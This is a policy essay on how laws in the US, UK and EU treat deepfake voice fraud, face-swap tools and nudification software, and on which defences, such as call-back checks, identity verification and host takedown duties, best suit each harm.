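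Voice fraud needs no special law, because fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. In November 2026 a federal judge in Florida sentenced David Sanchez to 47 months in prison for money laundering and aggravated identity theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes how he posed as the online streamer N3ON and convinced the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that N3ON would promote it. He sent them an AI-generated recording of the streamer's voice as confirmation and collected about $260,000. The department doesn't name the voice program, so it is unclear whether he used a hobbyist's tool.

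Sanchez lived in Florida, within easy reach of the court, but most of the scam compounds that buy live face swaps are in Southeast Asia. American investigators have had some success there. Chongluadao's translation of the Haotian AI report mentions a case in which they charged two people from China, seized cryptocurrency worth $700 million and closed a Telegram channel that recruited workers for a Cambodian compound.

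### Making or supplying a tool

Britain has made nudifying tools themselves illegal. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists the banned acts as making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply such a tool or service. The list doesn't mention payment, so a hobbyist who adapts a nudifier and gives it away seems as exposed to prosecution as a company that sells one.

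It is less clear how far the offence extends to general-purpose software. The factsheet describes a tool that "can generate or facilitate the generation of" fake intimate images, which is true of almost any open image model. Kingsley Napley describes tools supplied for the purpose of making such images, which would exclude Stable Diffusion but include an add-on with "nudify" in its name. The narrower reading fits the government's label, "nudification tools", but developers of general-purpose tools will want a court to confirm it.

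According to another law firm's guide, DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Act became law on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which advises police on the new offences, is dated 15 October. Police have therefore had very little time to build a case.

Two American states treat tool makers differently. In Tennessee it is an offence to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology designed to create the prohibited material. In Arkansas the attorney general can sue a developer whose image generator someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues point out that a nudifier nobody has used yet could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. Conversely, a general-purpose image model released without a filter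 could fall under Arkansas's law once someone misused it, but probably not under Tennessee's.

The other three of the five state laws require less of tool makers. California's and New York's concern sites that carry the images, and Texas's mentions developers of publicly available AI software in an exception.

Minnesota went furthest, with a 2026 law that was too recent to be included in the count of 63. It prohibits anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's record of the lawsuit over the law, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. A district judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable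 harm. On 2 October, after the law had been in force for two months, a federal appeals court put it on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

Officials have also used older laws and the TAKE IT DOWN Act against nudifiers. San Francisco's city attorney announced in June 2025 that his office had shut down ten such websites. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer nudifying tools. The FTC objected that these companies appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images. A company could fix that by adding a complaints form and still sell fake nudes. The FTC stressed that the letters were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law.

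### What did the seller know?

Prosecutors can't treat face-swapping software like a nudifier, because filmmakers and comedians use it too. According to Chongluadao's translation, Erin West, a former prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told Joseph Cox that to convict a seller of helping with fraud, prosecutors must prove the seller knew the customers were running a scam or deliberately ignored it.

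The US Supreme Court has defined *wilful blindness*, or deliberate ignorance, as believing that a fact is very probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A seller who merely failed to ask questions doesn't meet that test.

Two civil cases at the US Supreme Court suggest when software makers might be liable for misuse of their products. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack. The companies knew the group used their sites but had given it no special help. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the court held that companies that distribute a product while promoting its use for copyright infringement can be liable for their users' infringement. The distinction between making a tool available and encouraging its misuse applies well to deepfake software, though neither case concerned deepfakes.

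A hobbyist who publishes a general face swapper, knowing that some strangers will abuse it, is in much the same legal position as Twitter. DeepFaceLab's developers were in a weaker position because they used their page to send beginners to MrDeepFakes for help, which a court could see as encouragement. InsightFace forbids criminal use of inswapper and has no dealings with the people who download it, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that InsightFace knowingly helped any of them.

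Haotian AI would find it much harder to plead ignorance. It advertised on a marketplace for fraudsters, and its support staff sent Cox a picture of a video call with a police department's logo. Chainalysis found that its wallets had extensive dealings with money launderers and with suppliers of other scam technology. Chongluadao gave Cox screenshots in which the company offered to install its software on site in parts of Cambodia. A prosecutor's main difficulty would probably be arresting the sellers rather than proving what they knew.

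Knowledge is easier to prove when the product has no plausible honest use. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports on a Ukrainian developer whose website used AI to make fake identity documents. A federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail. Producing false identity documents is a crime in itself, so prosecutors did not need to trace what each customer did with them.

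### Sites that host images or models

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's rules for "covered platforms" took effect on 19 May 2026. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, describes these platforms as sites, apps and services that provide a forum for material from users. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the reported image and its duplicates. Platforms that fail to comply face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

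In May, the FTC reminded fifteen large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, of these duties. The FTC's 23 September notice, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), asks victims to report sites that miss the deadline. No FTC lawsuit under the Act was publicly known by early December. The first such lawsuit should help settle how hard a site must look for copies, which the compliance blog Tech Jack Solutions calls the least clear part of the law.

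Britain's Crime and Policing Act sets the same 48-hour limit and also requires companies to block re-uploads of the image, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). In September, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes.

These duties apply to pictures and videos, not models. A model-sharing site can host a LoRA that generates images of a particular woman without hosting any intimate images of her. If she asks the site to remove the file, the American 48-hour rule gives her little help. Lawmakers could close this gap by also letting people demand the removal of models of themselves. Those people would still have to find the models, which uploaders can disguise with meaningless names, as some did on Hugging Face.

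### Why compute thresholds miss hobbyists

The European Union's AI Act uses *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A graphics card that does 10^14 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold.

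A fan who trains a LoRA for 15 minutes on such a card uses

900 × 10^14 = 9 × 10^16 operations,

which is about 110 million times below the threshold. Even the base model falls well short. The developers of the first version of Stable Diffusion reported about 150,000 hours of training on specialised processors. If each processor managed 10^14 useful operations a second, the total was about 5 × 10^22.

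| Training | Operations | How far below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA, 15 minutes | 9 × 10^16 | 110 million times |
| All 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai, at 15 minutes each | 3 × 10^21 | 3,200 times |
| Stable Diffusion, first version | 5 × 10^22 | 190 times |

Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem, because one low enough to cover a single LoRA would also cover a great deal of ordinary work on a gaming PC. The EU chose compute as a rough measure of how capable a model is across many tasks, but a model needs very little general ability to put one woman's face on another woman's body.

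The Act also has lighter duties for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold, such as publishing a summary of the training data. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a model that generates text, speech, images or video usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. By the estimate above, the first Stable Diffusion used about half that many. Face swappers and voice converters perform a single task, so they would not count as general-purpose however much compute they used.

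Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If that rule applied to Stable Diffusion, a hobbyist would have to run one graphics card day and night for almost six years to cross the threshold. A LoRA trained in 15 minutes uses about 1/200,000 of that compute.

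Other parts of the Act don't depend on compute, but they mostly don't cover hobbyists either. Since August 2026, organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes have had to disclose that the material is artificial. This duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a fan who posts a fake for fun is usually exempt. The duty is also lighter for obvious art and satire.

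On 7 May 2026 European negotiators agreed on amendments to the Act. Tech Jack Solutions presents the amendments as a parallel to the American law on intimate images. They include a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A rule based on what a system does can cover a small nudifier that no compute threshold would. The ban's effect on base models will depend on how regulators treat a general-purpose model that only lacks a good filter.

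Britain has taken a similar approach to AI models optimised to create child abuse material. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering these models. The offence applies regardless of the amount of training, so it can include a small add-on that someone made at home.

### Should developers hold back, or should everyone else adapt?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's CSET, made the case for adaptation in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that few others have a dangerous capability when a developer first reaches it, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so preventing its spread would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and software. Toner calls the period before a capability becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*, and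 thinks society should use it to prepare.

The history of face swapping from a single photograph supports her view. InsightFace released the inswapper model in November 2022, and Haotian AI was taking payments eleven months later. By then nobody could withdraw the model, but a bank that had started changing its procedures in 2022 could have been ready.

Preparation can work well against fraud because the fraudster has to make someone believe the fake. In a *call-back check*, an employee who gets an unusual request hangs up and calls the supposed caller on a number the company already has. The quality of the fake then no longer matters, because the employee is speaking to the real person. The check also defeats the trick NCC Group's testers used to make a call appear to come from the right number. If a company makes 1,000 unusual payments a year and each check takes five minutes, the checks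 take about 83 hours a year, which is small compared with the roughly $25 million that Arup lost.

Families can do something similar by ringing the grandson back or agreeing on a private question. Call-backs don't help romance fraud victims, because there is no real person to ring. Delaying large payments to new recipients helps these victims more. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most victims who are tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000, which gives the companies a reason to stop suspicious payments. The scheme doesn't cover cryptocurrency payments, which pig-butchering scammers often demand.

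Stronger identity checks work especially well against face swaps. A bank that relies on a selfie has to decide whether the face is real, but reading the chip in the customer's passport gives it evidence that no face swapper can produce. Requiring the chip makes it harder for people without a modern passport or phone to open an account, and it means banks store more personal data. Detection software is a weaker defence. According to Chongluadao's translation, Zoom told Cox that it would add a deepfake detector to its calls in summer 2026, but one detector had already passed nearly all of Haotian's fakes as genuine.

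Toner's argument is much less convincing for sexual images, which do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. Labels and watermarks may help against voice cloning and political fakes, as Ding and Suresh note, because those harms depend on deception. Schools can punish offenders and support victims, and websites can remove copies faster, but only after someone has made the image.

The original face swap also had no adaptation buffer, because the abuse began with the first videos. When a company releases a model's weights on the day it announces the model, the buffer may again be close to zero. If developers first offered such models only through their own services, everyone else would have time to prepare, so holding models back and adapting to them are less opposed than they seem.

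Safeguards before release also have limits. A developer can filter sexual images out of the training data, test whether fine-tuning restores the model's ability to generate them, and delay the release if it does. But the developer can't do anything about models that people already have. Ding and Suresh add that many recommended safeguards, such as blocking certain words, assume that the user types a request, so they don't work on a nudifier whose only input is a photograph. Filtering for consent is also difficult, because a picture of an adult doesn't show whether the person agreed to it.

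### What would each proposal cost?

Laws that punish people for how they use a tool do the least damage to art and open-source work, because they don't restrict the tools themselves. But police must identify each offender to enforce these laws. They will probably do more to deter a teenager who knows his classmates could report him than an anonymous regular on 4chan.

The 48-hour rule puts more lawful material at risk. A site that wrongly keeps an image up can face a $53,088 penalty, while the Act sets no penalty for wrongly removing one. A busy moderator will therefore tend to delete before checking, and someone could exploit this by reporting a news photograph or a cartoon of a politician. Cole notes that free-speech advocates have warned of this kind of misuse and censorship. A quick appeal process and a penalty for knowingly false reports would reduce the problem.

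Laws against tools can be much too broad. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt and has no sympathy for nudifiers or Grok, calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad and pretty clearly unconstitutional". MPR News describes the ban as applying regardless of consent, so it could cover software that an artist uses on her own self-portrait. A large company such as xAI can afford to challenge such a law, but an unpaid developer facing a possible $500,000 penalty would probably delete the project, even if it was a general photo editor.

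Researchers need some legal protection too. They can't train a detector to recognise a program's fakes without running the program, and they may have to share copies with colleagues. Britain's offence covers making and supplying a nudifier, so sharing one for research could be risky unless the law or prosecutors allow it.

Release safeguards mainly burden the companies that train base models, and those companies can best afford them. But filters also remove some nude art and medical pictures, and fewer open releases would make researchers and small firms more dependent on large companies. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a new video model that is far better than anything already freely available than for another image model of ordinary quality.

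### Which rules suit faces, voices and images?

The table gives a judgement of how much each proposal could add from now on, given the tools that people already have.

| Proposal | Live face swaps | Cloned voices | Image and video models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Little | Little | Much, for major new models |
| Duties on hosts | Some | Some | Much |
| Penalties for use | Some | Some | Much, where police can find the offender |
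| Adaptation | Much | Much | Little |

Release safeguards could add little protection against face-swapping because inswapper is already on so many computers. A filter for voice cloning would have to recognise fraud in ordinary speech, since a scam call may use the same words as a genuine one. A commercial cloning service can at least ask for proof that the speaker agreed. A free program that runs at home can include the same check, but users can remove it.

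Legal duties on hosts matter most for image abuse because so much of it now passes through websites, including nudifiers, model-sharing sites and browser-based tools. For fraud, it may be more useful to target the companies that help scammers find victims. In September 2026, the FTC asked for public comment on whether to extend its impersonation rule to advertising systems that may promote such scams, according to Newsroom America.

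If a government could adopt only one new measure against each harm, the best choice against voice fraud would probably be a required delay and call-back for unusual payments. For live face swaps, it would be identity checks that don't rely on a face alone. For sexual images, it would be requiring websites that run image tools to check both the request and the result, which can stop a casual user before there is any picture to remove.
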